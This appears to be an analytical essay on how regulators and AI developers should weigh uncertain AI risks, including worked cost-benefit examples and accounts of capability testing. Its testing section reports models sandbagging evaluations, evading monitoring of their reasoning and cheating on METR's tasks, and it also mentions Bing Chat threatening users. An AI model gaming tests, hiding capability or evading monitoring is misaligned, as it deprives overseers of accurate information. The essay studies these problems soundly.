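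Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life together with the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal content. Even if this duty exists, a government would still have to decide which models to restrict and how.

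### The case for evidence first

SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, and several colleagues opposed the bill in a letter to Newsom. They wrote that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of that kind from advanced models, and objected to the bill's emphasis on hypothetical risks. They also worried about its effect on American competitiveness.

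The letter had a point about demonstrated harm in 2024. But no company can demonstrate mass casualties without causing them, so the same statement could be true of a dangerous model until it caused a disaster. Evidence of dangerous capability can arrive earlier. A legislator who asks for evidence should say whether evidence of capability would be enough or whether harm must be demonstrated.

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard". This leaves room for lighter measures on weaker evidence. They asked researchers and policymakers to classify the risks, study how much AI adds to each, list the possible policies and work out in advance which would suit which circumstances.

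A practical argument for evidence-first policy is that a rule written before anyone understands a danger may burden useful work and still miss the danger. For example, a government worried about the pathogen model might forbid developers to train models on virology papers. Vaccine researchers would have a worse tool, while an attacker could still read the papers. Companies that had paid to comply might also defend the rule to keep out cheaper competitors.

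Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They argue that policymakers should not act on estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence because there is no past data with which to calibrate them. Gardiner, by contrast, treats the same ignorance as one of his conditions for caution. A lack of probabilities therefore cannot settle the dispute on its own. The answer also depends on how bad the worst outcome would be and how much people would give up by taking the precaution.

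### The demand to show marginal risk

Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with existing computer systems. The idea is sound. If an attacker would succeed 4 times in 100 with existing tools and 5 times in 100 with a new model, restricting the model can prevent at most one of those five successes.

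The same comparison applies to benefits. If a rival's model would help the attacker almost as much, it would probably help honest users almost as much too, so they would lose little from the restriction. A low marginal risk therefore weakens the case for a restriction, but it often also weakens one of the main objections, that honest users lose the benefits. The developer still bears the cost of running the restriction and loses income to its rival.

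The result also depends on the baseline. Casado compares AI with existing computer systems, but a developer might compare its model with the best AI model already available. That baseline rises every time someone releases a stronger model. For the hiring model, the natural baseline is the human recruiters, and perhaps nobody has measured their bias.

Casado complained that the discussion of marginal risk still rested largely on "research questions and hypotheticals". Measuring that risk requires uplift trials and access to the models, which the developers control. If a government must know the marginal risk before it regulates, and only the developers can provide that knowledge, a developer that doesn't want to be regulated has a reason not to provide it.

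### Who collects the evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but their main argument against a high standard of proof is that the existing evidence is biased by who collects it and by what is easy to study. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure.

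Some harms are easier to measure than others. A tester can quickly check whether a model insults an ethnic group, but subtly less flattering descriptions of the group's members are harder to detect. Harms without precedent have no record at all. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues say those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

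Financial ties may add to the bias, since many AI researchers work for technology companies or have received funding from them. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen authors on Bommasani's article had industry affiliations that it did not list. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. These affiliations are a reason to check the article's argument, but they do not refute it.

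Some biases can exaggerate risk rather than hide it. A researcher who finds something alarming may get more attention than one who finds nothing, and a company can use a warning to advertise how powerful its model is. Casper and colleagues give these pressures much less space than the ones that hide harm. Their evidence shows that a lack of published harms is weak proof of safety, but it does not show how large the hidden harms are.

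*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments that people and organisations had sent to US federal agencies about AI. For comments of the same length, those from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. The researchers see a conflict between this finding and industry's calls for evidence-based policy. However, a count of citations does not measure their quality. Trade associations, which typically represent industry, also cited about 1.7 times as much as individual businesses, so regulators may have received industry's evidence through them.

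### Rules on process and rules on substance

Casper and colleagues' proposal distinguishes rules on substance, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from rules on process, which limit how they go about their work. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a rule on substance, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a rule on process. They argue that uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a rule on substance, though not always a decisive one. In their view, it is a reason to adopt a rule on process sooner, because such rules produce the missing evidence.

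They list fifteen measures that governments could take without first deciding which dangers are real. For example, governments could require developers to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders do the same and report serious incidents. Governments could also protect employees who report violations. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

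A duty to keep records also changes what companies write down. Lawyers commonly warn companies that a memo about a possible defect may be used as evidence against them, which gives engineers a reason to say nothing. If every developer must document its risks, and courts can compare one company's records with its peers', keeping sparse records also becomes a legal risk.

Critics reply that such duties are burdensome and could lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised many of these steps, and that heavier regulation would follow only if the new information persuaded people it was necessary. That answer is convincing for registration and incident reports, but less so for a compulsory outside assessment before launch. If assessing the pathogen model took six months, the rule would restrict the model for six months, even though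 it was formally a rule about process.

### What waiting costs

Governments that wait for better evidence may act too late to prevent harm, which is one side of the "evidence dilemma" mentioned earlier. Bengio and colleagues say the dilemma arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

The danger of waiting depends on how the harm grows. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare some AI risks to a pandemic, in which closing borders early works far better than closing them once the disease is everywhere. If a harm doubled every month, for example, a regulator who waited six months would face 64 times as much of it. The burden of an early restriction often grows only in proportion to how long it lasts. A precaution can then pass a cost-benefit test even when the evidence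 is incomplete. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators might tighten safety standards when interim tests show dangerous capabilities, without waiting for the final results.

This argument covers only harms that spread. A flaw in a model that controls power stations might cause such harm, because one failure can lead to others. The hiring model's harm grows roughly with the number of applications it sorts, so a week's delay in restricting it adds about a week's worth of unfair rankings. A model's benefits can also multiply, for instance when researchers build on one another's discoveries, and then an early restriction gives up more benefit than Kolt and colleagues suppose.

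Rules on process, such as required tests and incident reports, make the dilemma less severe because the government learns something while it waits. They do not remove it, because on the pathogen model's launch date the company must still decide, with whatever evidence it has, whether to release the model or hold it back.

### Where the two sides agree and where they part

The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Bommasani and his co-authors called for a registry, testing, incident reports and monitoring, but did not say how regulators should bring these about. In another article, published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and a larger group argued that policy should actively help to generate evidence. On the precautionary side, Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can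 justify delaying a ban, and Taleb and colleagues leave local harms to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Nearly everyone named here could agree to test the hiring model before deciding whether to restrict it.

People who put evidence first and people who favour precaution disagree about whether governments should compel companies to collect evidence or only encourage them, and about what should happen in the meantime. Those who put evidence first would launch the pathogen model on time, monitor its use and restrict it if trouble appeared, while those who favour precaution would block the worrying answers until the biologists had finished their work.

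If the model stays on the company's servers, the disagreement is fairly small, because the company can add or lift a block within days and most users would never notice. The evidence-first approach still has a weakness, since an attacker keeps any answer the model has already given. If the company plans an open-weight release, evidence that arrives a month later is too late to change the decision. The case is strongest here for requiring the company to show first that the model is safe enough.

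## How likely must the danger be for restriction to be worth its cost?

How much evidence a restriction needs depends on the benefits it would take away and the harm it could prevent. Blocking a few questions to prevent an epidemic requires far less evidence than withholding a whole model to prevent petty fraud. Four quantities are enough to make the comparison.

Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, and L the loss if the company releases a dangerous model. A restriction prevents a share e of that loss, and costs C whether the model is dangerous or not. Releasing the model then has an expected loss (the average over many such decisions) of p × L. Restricting it has an expected loss of C + p × (1 − e) × L, because some of the harm happens anyway. Restricting is the better choice when

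p × e × L > C

so the break-even probability is C / (e × L).

A company and a government may fill in this formula differently. The company counts its lost sales in C, although society loses little if the customers buy a similar product from a rival. It may also exclude from L any harm to strangers that nobody can make it pay for. The examples below take society's point of view.

Expressing L in money means putting a price on lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a typical American figure of about $10 million per life, so 10,000 deaths count as a loss of $100 billion. Taleb and colleagues would make L infinite in cases of ruin, so any probability above zero would justify any restriction that reduced the risk.

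### How much harm can a restriction prevent?

People easily overestimate e. Suppose 100 attackers would each carry out one attack with a dangerous model if a company released it, but the company gives access only to a vetted group. Of the attackers, 25 switch to a rival's model, 15 get access through someone in the group, and 10 use a stolen copy of the weights. If the attacks are equally harmful, the restriction prevents half the loss, so e is 0.5. The frightened official Sunstein and Zeckhauser had in mind would act as if e were 1, and would restrict the model at half the minimum probability that could justify doing so.

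The value of e also changes over time. It falls when a rival publishes a comparable model, so a restriction that was justified in January may not be justified in June. It could even be negative, for instance if users moved to a rival with weaker safeguards, and then no probability of danger would justify the restriction.

The calculation should account for rivals' models only once, so if L already excludes attacks that people could carry out with them, those attacks should not be subtracted again in e.

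### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, withholding the model that gave worrying answers about pathogens would cost $2 billion. Releasing it would cost $100 billion if it is dangerous, and withholding it would prevent half of that loss. The break-even probability of danger is 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%.

The company's biologists put the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%, so on present evidence the company should withhold it. However, they could first run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models like this one, the results would be:

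| | Test flags the model | Test does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe enough | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Of the 170 models the test flags, 80 are dangerous, so a positive result raises the probability of danger from 10% to 47%. Of the 830 others, 20 are dangerous, so a negative result lowers it to 2.4%. Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the table. It multiplies the odds of danger before the test by how many times as common the result is among dangerous models as among safe ones. The odds start at 1 to 9, and a positive result is eight times as common among dangerous models, so the odds become 8 to 9, or 47%.

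The break-even probability of 4% lies between the 2.4% chance of danger after a negative result and the 47% chance after a positive one, so the company should withhold the model only after a positive result. Without the test, it would withhold the model at an expected loss of $7 billion, made up of the $2 billion cost of withholding and $5 billion of expected harm that withholding doesn't prevent. With the test, the expected loss falls to $6.34 billion. The company should therefore run the test if it costs less than the $0.66 billion difference, which economists call the value of information. The company gains because avoiding the $2 billion cost in 83% of cases outweighs the extra harm in the 2% of cases where the test misses a dangerous model.

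If the possible loss is ten times larger, at $1,000 billion, the break-even probability falls to 0.4%. A negative result still leaves the probability of danger at 2.4%, six times the break-even, so the company should withhold the model whatever the test shows, and the test has no value for this decision. For a negative result to justify release, the test would have to catch about 97% of dangerous models. Reducing false alarms would hardly help, because even a test that never flagged a safe model would have to catch about 96% of the dangerous ones.

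The company might run several tests. A second negative result would lower the probability to about 0.5%, and a third to about 0.1%, which is below the break-even point. But this works only if the tests' errors are independent. If all three used the same questions, a dangerous model that passed one would probably pass the others.

### When is "we cannot rule it out" a good reason?

Taken literally, "we cannot rule it out" means only that p is above zero, which is true of every model. It is a good reason for a restriction when p is still above the break-even probability after the best available tests. In the example, p is 2.4% after a negative test. The company can honestly give this reason for withholding the model if the possible loss is $1,000 billion, but if the loss is $100 billion, 2.4% is too low to justify withholding it, even though the danger still cannot be ruled out.

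The phrase is a better reason for a cheap restriction than for an expensive one. Suppose L is $100 billion, and blocking only questions about pathogens would cost $0.1 billion and prevent 30% of the loss. The block breaks even when p is 0.33%, so it is worth having even after a negative test. Withholding the whole model would prevent another 20% of the loss for another $1.9 billion. The extra step is worth it only if p is above 1.9 / (0.2 × 100), or 9.5%. A developer should therefore compare each restriction with the next weaker one. If it compared withholding only with unrestricted release, it would find a break-even of 4% and might withhold a model when p is 6%, even though the block alone would be better.

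By this reasoning, the companies that added safeguards in 2025, when tests could not rule out biological danger, may have chosen sensibly even if the danger was unlikely. It does not support withholding the hiring model on suspicion alone. If withholding the model cost $5 million and would prevent 80% of a possible $50 million loss, the suspicion would have to be at least 12.5% likely to be right for withholding to be worth the cost. A test with paired applications would be a cheap way to check the suspicion.

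### Waiting for better evidence

So far we have assumed that the company makes a single, permanent choice. If better evidence is coming, the company should also consider how easily it could reverse that choice.

Suppose the company thinks the pathogen model is only 3% likely to be dangerous. That is below the 4% break-even, so if its only options were to release the model now or withhold it for good, the company should release it, at an expected loss of $3 billion. But suppose the release would be open-weight, and therefore irreversible, and that the same test as before will be ready in a month. If the company waits and follows the result, its expected loss falls to about $2.04 billion, so waiting is worth up to $0.96 billion. If a month's delay cost $20 million, the company should release the weights immediately only if it thought the danger less than about 0.6% likely.

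Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, developed this idea in 1974. Arrow and Fisher had in mind decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Because the wilderness cannot be restored after building, waiting preserves the freedom to decide later. That freedom has a value, known as option value, which an irreversible step destroys. Such a step should therefore meet a higher standard than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would set. This holds even for someone who has no aversion to risk and cares only about the average result.

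If the model stays on the company's servers, the company can release it now and withdraw it in a month. If the benefits and harms both build up steadily, the ordinary 4% rule applies to that month as it does to the whole period. Harms don't build up steadily when an attacker needs only one copied answer.

Waiting has option value only if someone is going to learn something. A month in which nobody tests the model is simply a cost.

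### What economists conclude about AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to the spread of AI through the economy. In their mathematical model, AI may have disastrous uses, and some industries that adopt it will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. An industry should adopt AI when the extra output today exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it.

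They illustrate the result by assuming a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and an industry using AI then has a 50% chance of being unable to stop using it. An industry that adopts AI at the start therefore runs a risk of about 0.5% a year (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5) of being caught in a disaster. After 20 years without one, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8%. The best policy is to adopt AI slowly at first and speed up later, reaching full adoption in about 40 years if AI raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%.

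If AI raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster progress then makes it worse to be stuck with a harmful technology, while a short delay gives up only a small part of a very large future benefit. This result holds only when the damage in an industry would exceed what AI produces there. If the damage is smaller, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

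Their case for waiting also depends on people learning about the danger as time passes, however little they use AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, drops that assumption. In his two-period model, people may learn about a harm only by using the technology, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to notice the harm.

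Suppose that using an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but also damage of 5 if the system is harmful, and that there is a 30% chance it is. The expected result of using it for one period is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so a government that expected to learn nothing would forbid it. But if one period of full use would reveal whether the system is harmful, the government could stop if it is and continue if it isn't. This adds a 70% chance of gaining 1 in the second period. That later gain is worth 0.9 today, so the chance of it is worth 0.63. The trial therefore has an expected gain of 0.13 and is worth making.

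Gans's results depend on whether people can later stop using the system. In the table, an optimist is someone who would adopt AI without further evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| Where the evidence comes from | If people can stop using AI | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Learning favours earlier adoption | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may start sooner |
| Laboratory tests | Learning makes no difference to early adoption | Optimists should slow down; nothing changes for pessimists |

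The kind of harm therefore matters more than any general view about AI. Gans points out that a laboratory can't easily show how students' habits will change when a whole school system has a chatbot. But biologists can compare the pathogen model's answers with a library's before anyone else sees them, whereas learning from its use would mean waiting for an attack. Gans's argument is a good reason to release a model whose possible harms are gradual and visible, but not to release one that might help to start an epidemic.

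A limited release lies between laboratory testing and general use. In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either allow a release or require a trial with a limited group of users, then use the results to decide whether to permit a wider release. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than the public, and the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs. A trial with vetted users would reveal many faults in a model but less about misuse, because vetting is meant to keep attackers out.

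Jones asks whether humanity should use advanced AI at all if it might cause extinction. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use, though he calls such risk figures "completely made up". A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a person's annual consumption, so a 1% risk costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. At a 2% risk the cost rises to 12%, and they should stop at once.

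Even at 1% they should stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption as people grow richer. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If it loses value slowly (logarithmic utility, where a standard measure of risk aversion equals 1), they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster (risk aversion of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

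In a second version, the risk comes all at once when people adopt AI. With risk aversion at 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for infinite consumption. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk at 10% growth would rise to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. This suggests that a developer estimating C may need to give much more weight to delayed cures than to delayed conveniences.

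Jones's calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to more caution. He leaves out delaying AI while researchers make it safer. His figures show how strongly the answer depends on people's values, but a developer can't determine from them whether to release its next model.

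### When several developers can release

Even a developer that does every calculation correctly may be one of several with a similar model. If any of them publishes its model's weights, the others cannot reverse the release, so the most optimistic developer makes the decision for all of them.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows why this leads to too many releases even if everyone means well. One of its examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* decided that openness would do more good than harm and published the mechanism.

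In one mathematical model, each person estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose that publishing an AI model's weights would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and that the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that publication would be good. The chance that at least one developer thinks so is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. This can happen even if none of them is careless or greedy, and commercial pressure would raise the chances further.

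The developers could share their test results, which might settle the disagreement. If they can't, each can ask what it should believe if it were the only one in favour, since its decision matters most in that case. Under one set of assumptions, each of four developers should publish only if its own estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. They could also leave the decision to a law or an institution. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action, although Bostrom and colleagues do not recommend it.

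The same problem can lead to too much restriction. If every member of a panel must approve a release, the most pessimistic member decides. With the same errors, four reviewers would about half the time block a model whose true value is +1.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without others' consent, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. The calculation also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Developers who read the same papers and run the same tests will often be wrong together, so adding a fifth developer may increase the danger less than calculated. Still, Bostrom and colleagues' argument gives a developer a reason to distrust its own optimism when several well-informed rivals have looked at similar models and held them back. The value of e is also lower for those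 rivals, because their restrictions prevent little once someone else has published.

### Can anyone trust the probabilities?

These calculations need a value for p. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a usable estimate for human extinction, because forecasters have neither past cases nor a theory to base one on. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen many small ones and understand the physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among people with a strong record of forecasting other events was 0.38%.

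A forecaster's good record doesn't show whether to believe their estimates of rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1%. With one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that a perfectly accurate forecaster was better than this one. Someone could therefore exaggerate every rare danger a thousandfold without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

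They object only to using forecasts of extinction in public policy, and allow that forecasts may help companies. Estimates for the pathogen model would rest on more evidence, because testers can measure how well novices do with its help. The number of people who would attempt an attack is harder to estimate, so the 10% in the worked example would, in practice, be partly a guess.

A government that allows a release after weighing the costs is acting as if p were below the break-even value, even if it never names a number.

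One reply is to use a range. Suppose the experts agree only that the pathogen model's chance of being dangerous is somewhere between 1% and 20%. With the earlier costs, the expected losses in billions of dollars are:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release without limits | Block pathogen questions | Withhold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 14.1 | 12.0 |

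The block does better than unrestricted release in every row, so the experts can agree on it without settling their dispute. Whether to go further and withhold the model depends on whether p is above 9.5%, and more testing could help settle that question. Looking for a choice that does well under all the estimates is useful when a restriction that sacrifices little of the model's benefit would prevent a good part of the harm. It helps less with an open-weight release, because the company can't block questions on a copy that someone else controls.

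Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, so it needs no probabilities. In this example it favours withholding the model, since the worst outcome is then a loss of $52 billion instead of $100 billion. But it would give the same answer if the chance of danger were one in a billion. Gardiner avoids this by requiring the outcome to be realistic, which still takes a rough judgement of probability. Another version of the rule keeps the range of probability estimates and chooses the option that does best under the most alarming one. The most pessimistic forecaster then determines the decision.

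Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept that current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine a decision, but would still use them. They recommend that AI companies state how much risk is acceptable, as American aviation does. There, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI companies would use their limit to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding about a model. The estimates would be no more reliable, but a company would have to argue about them before it has a finished model and a launch date, when it has less reason to prefer a convenient answer.

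None of these replies works well for extinction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, even without counting future generations. A restriction that cost $2 billion and prevented half of that loss would break even if the probability of extinction were 1 in 20 million. Every median in the forecasting tournament is far higher, though those forecasts concern AI as a whole and not one model. A developer could not learn from any test or track record whether its own model's chance of causing extinction is 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10 billion, yet only the first would justify the restriction.

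## What can tests of dangerous capabilities show, and what can they not rule out?

Tests are more useful for questions narrower than whether AI could cause extinction, such as whether a model can break into a protected computer or guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. A test that finds a dangerous ability is usually convincing, but one that finds nothing is much harder to interpret.

### How testers build a capability test

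Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can break into a bank's network. The testers can't attack a real bank, so they choose a task that resembles such an attack, such as retrieving a file hidden on a copy of a bank's server. They decide which tools the model may use, because a model that can run programs and read the error messages will do better than one that can only write text. They also decide how many attempts it gets and how to score them, ideally by an objective rule, like whether the model produced the file's contents. People attempt the same task as a baseline, because a score of 40% looks more alarming if most professionals fail than if they score 90%.

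Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it could do for an attacker who had jailbroken it or stolen its weights.

If a model breaks into a test server and retrieves a file, that one success shows it can break into a server of that kind. If it fails, the testers know only that it failed at that task, with those tools, in that many attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 attempt in 100. Testers who make 30 attempts will see no success about 74% of the time, and may conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 300 attempts will succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that failures do little to set the attacker back, which is often true of attacks on software but rarely of laboratory work.

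Successes need checking too. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory alone was unlikely to explain its success.

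### Why a failed test proves little

Testers may not find everything the model can do. A model that gives a vague answer about a pathogen may lack the knowledge, or it may need a better question, more time or another tool. A test team has a few weeks before launch, whereas thousands of users may spend months looking for ways to get more out of the model.

A model can also become more dangerous after the test, when someone connects it to better tools or trains it further. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tried to allow for this by assessing future development as well. It found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to let them automate AI research or copy themselves and operate outside human control. It later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step along the same path. Such an argument needs a measure of how far a model still is from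 danger.

Some models detect that they are being tested and could deliberately fail, which researchers call sandbagging. A model's failure to produce an attack is therefore less reliable evidence than a success, because a model can't fake a working attack. OpenAI acknowledged that awareness of testing limits what its results for GPT-6 Astra show about the model's behaviour. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this awareness, according to OpenAI's system card (a report on a model's test results), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It also scored slightly lower than its predecessor on one group of biology tests. thezvi wonders whether it was sandbagging, but such a small fall could have other causes.

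Testers can look for sandbagging in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring.

A test can also become too easy. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench showed that its ability was at least as high as the test could measure, but not how much higher.

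The worked example about withholding a model used a hypothetical test that catches 80% of dangerous models. Nobody knows this figure for real tests. Calculating it would require running the test on a set of models already known to be dangerous and counting how many it caught.

### A measure at its limit

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's staff estimate it by giving the model tasks of different lengths. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

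For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range is less than a working day, which helped METR to argue that the model was low-risk. But by May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To measure longer horizons, it would need many tasks that take skilled people several days, and it would have to find out how long people actually take to complete them.

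In June it ran into a further problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated on some of the tasks, and the result depended on how METR counted those attempts. METR (2026) gave three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Estimate far outside the reliable range |

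Each way of scoring these attempts has a fault. A model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

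METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released months earlier, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Developers could therefore reassure people, or critics alarm them, by choosing which figure to quote. To form its own view, METR also relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its outside judgement depended partly on the developer's results.

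### When "we cannot rule it out" became a rule

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. The company must therefore strengthen safeguards if it tries and fails to rule out the danger, even if tests have not demonstrated it.

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It had shown that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, but applied them anyway.

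Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision to TIME (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). In trials graded by biosecurity experts, Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards had helped novices significantly more than Google search or earlier models did. Kaplan said that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". He said he treated biology differently from other dangers because most terrorist methods might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions.

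His argument relies on the size of the possible loss, and it is persuasive here because the restriction was narrow. Classifiers screened for long chains of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic did not try to withhold single facts that anyone could look up. Kaplan said the company was trying to block only the worst biological weapons, not all of them. Most customers lost very little, and the company could relax the safeguards if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

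Anthropic's policy has a higher level of protection for more dangerous models, and before launching Claude Opus 4 the company still had to show that the model did not need it. The rule therefore gives a doubtful result a cautious default at one threshold, but a developer still has to rely on negative results to show that a model falls below the next.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system had reached that level, and described the decision as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had set out its preparations a month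 earlier, as its models approached the threshold.

The precaution later became routine. OpenAI began planning and testing as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and in June 2026 it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. This way, safeguards are ready when a model needs them, but a customer who reads that OpenAI treats a model as High can't tell whether a test found the dangerous ability or merely failed to rule it out.

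### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to a finding

In less than four weeks, OpenAI went from failing to rule out "Critical" cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra to finding it. Critical is the level above High. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

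On 7 August 2026, after several days of strong test results, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical, and on 1 September OpenAI said that it was.

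The evidence had changed in between, though the model may not have. The new test used recent flaws, which reduced the worry about contamination, and during it Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also tried the model on a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, it found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

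These results are much stronger evidence than a high benchmark score, because the software was real and the model had no published solution to copy. OpenAI still had to judge whether they met its threshold, which refers to "many" critical systems, while the examples it described come from a browser and an operating system. Outsiders could not repeat the work from the announcement alone, though OpenAI said it was reporting the two flaws from the test to the software's maintainers.

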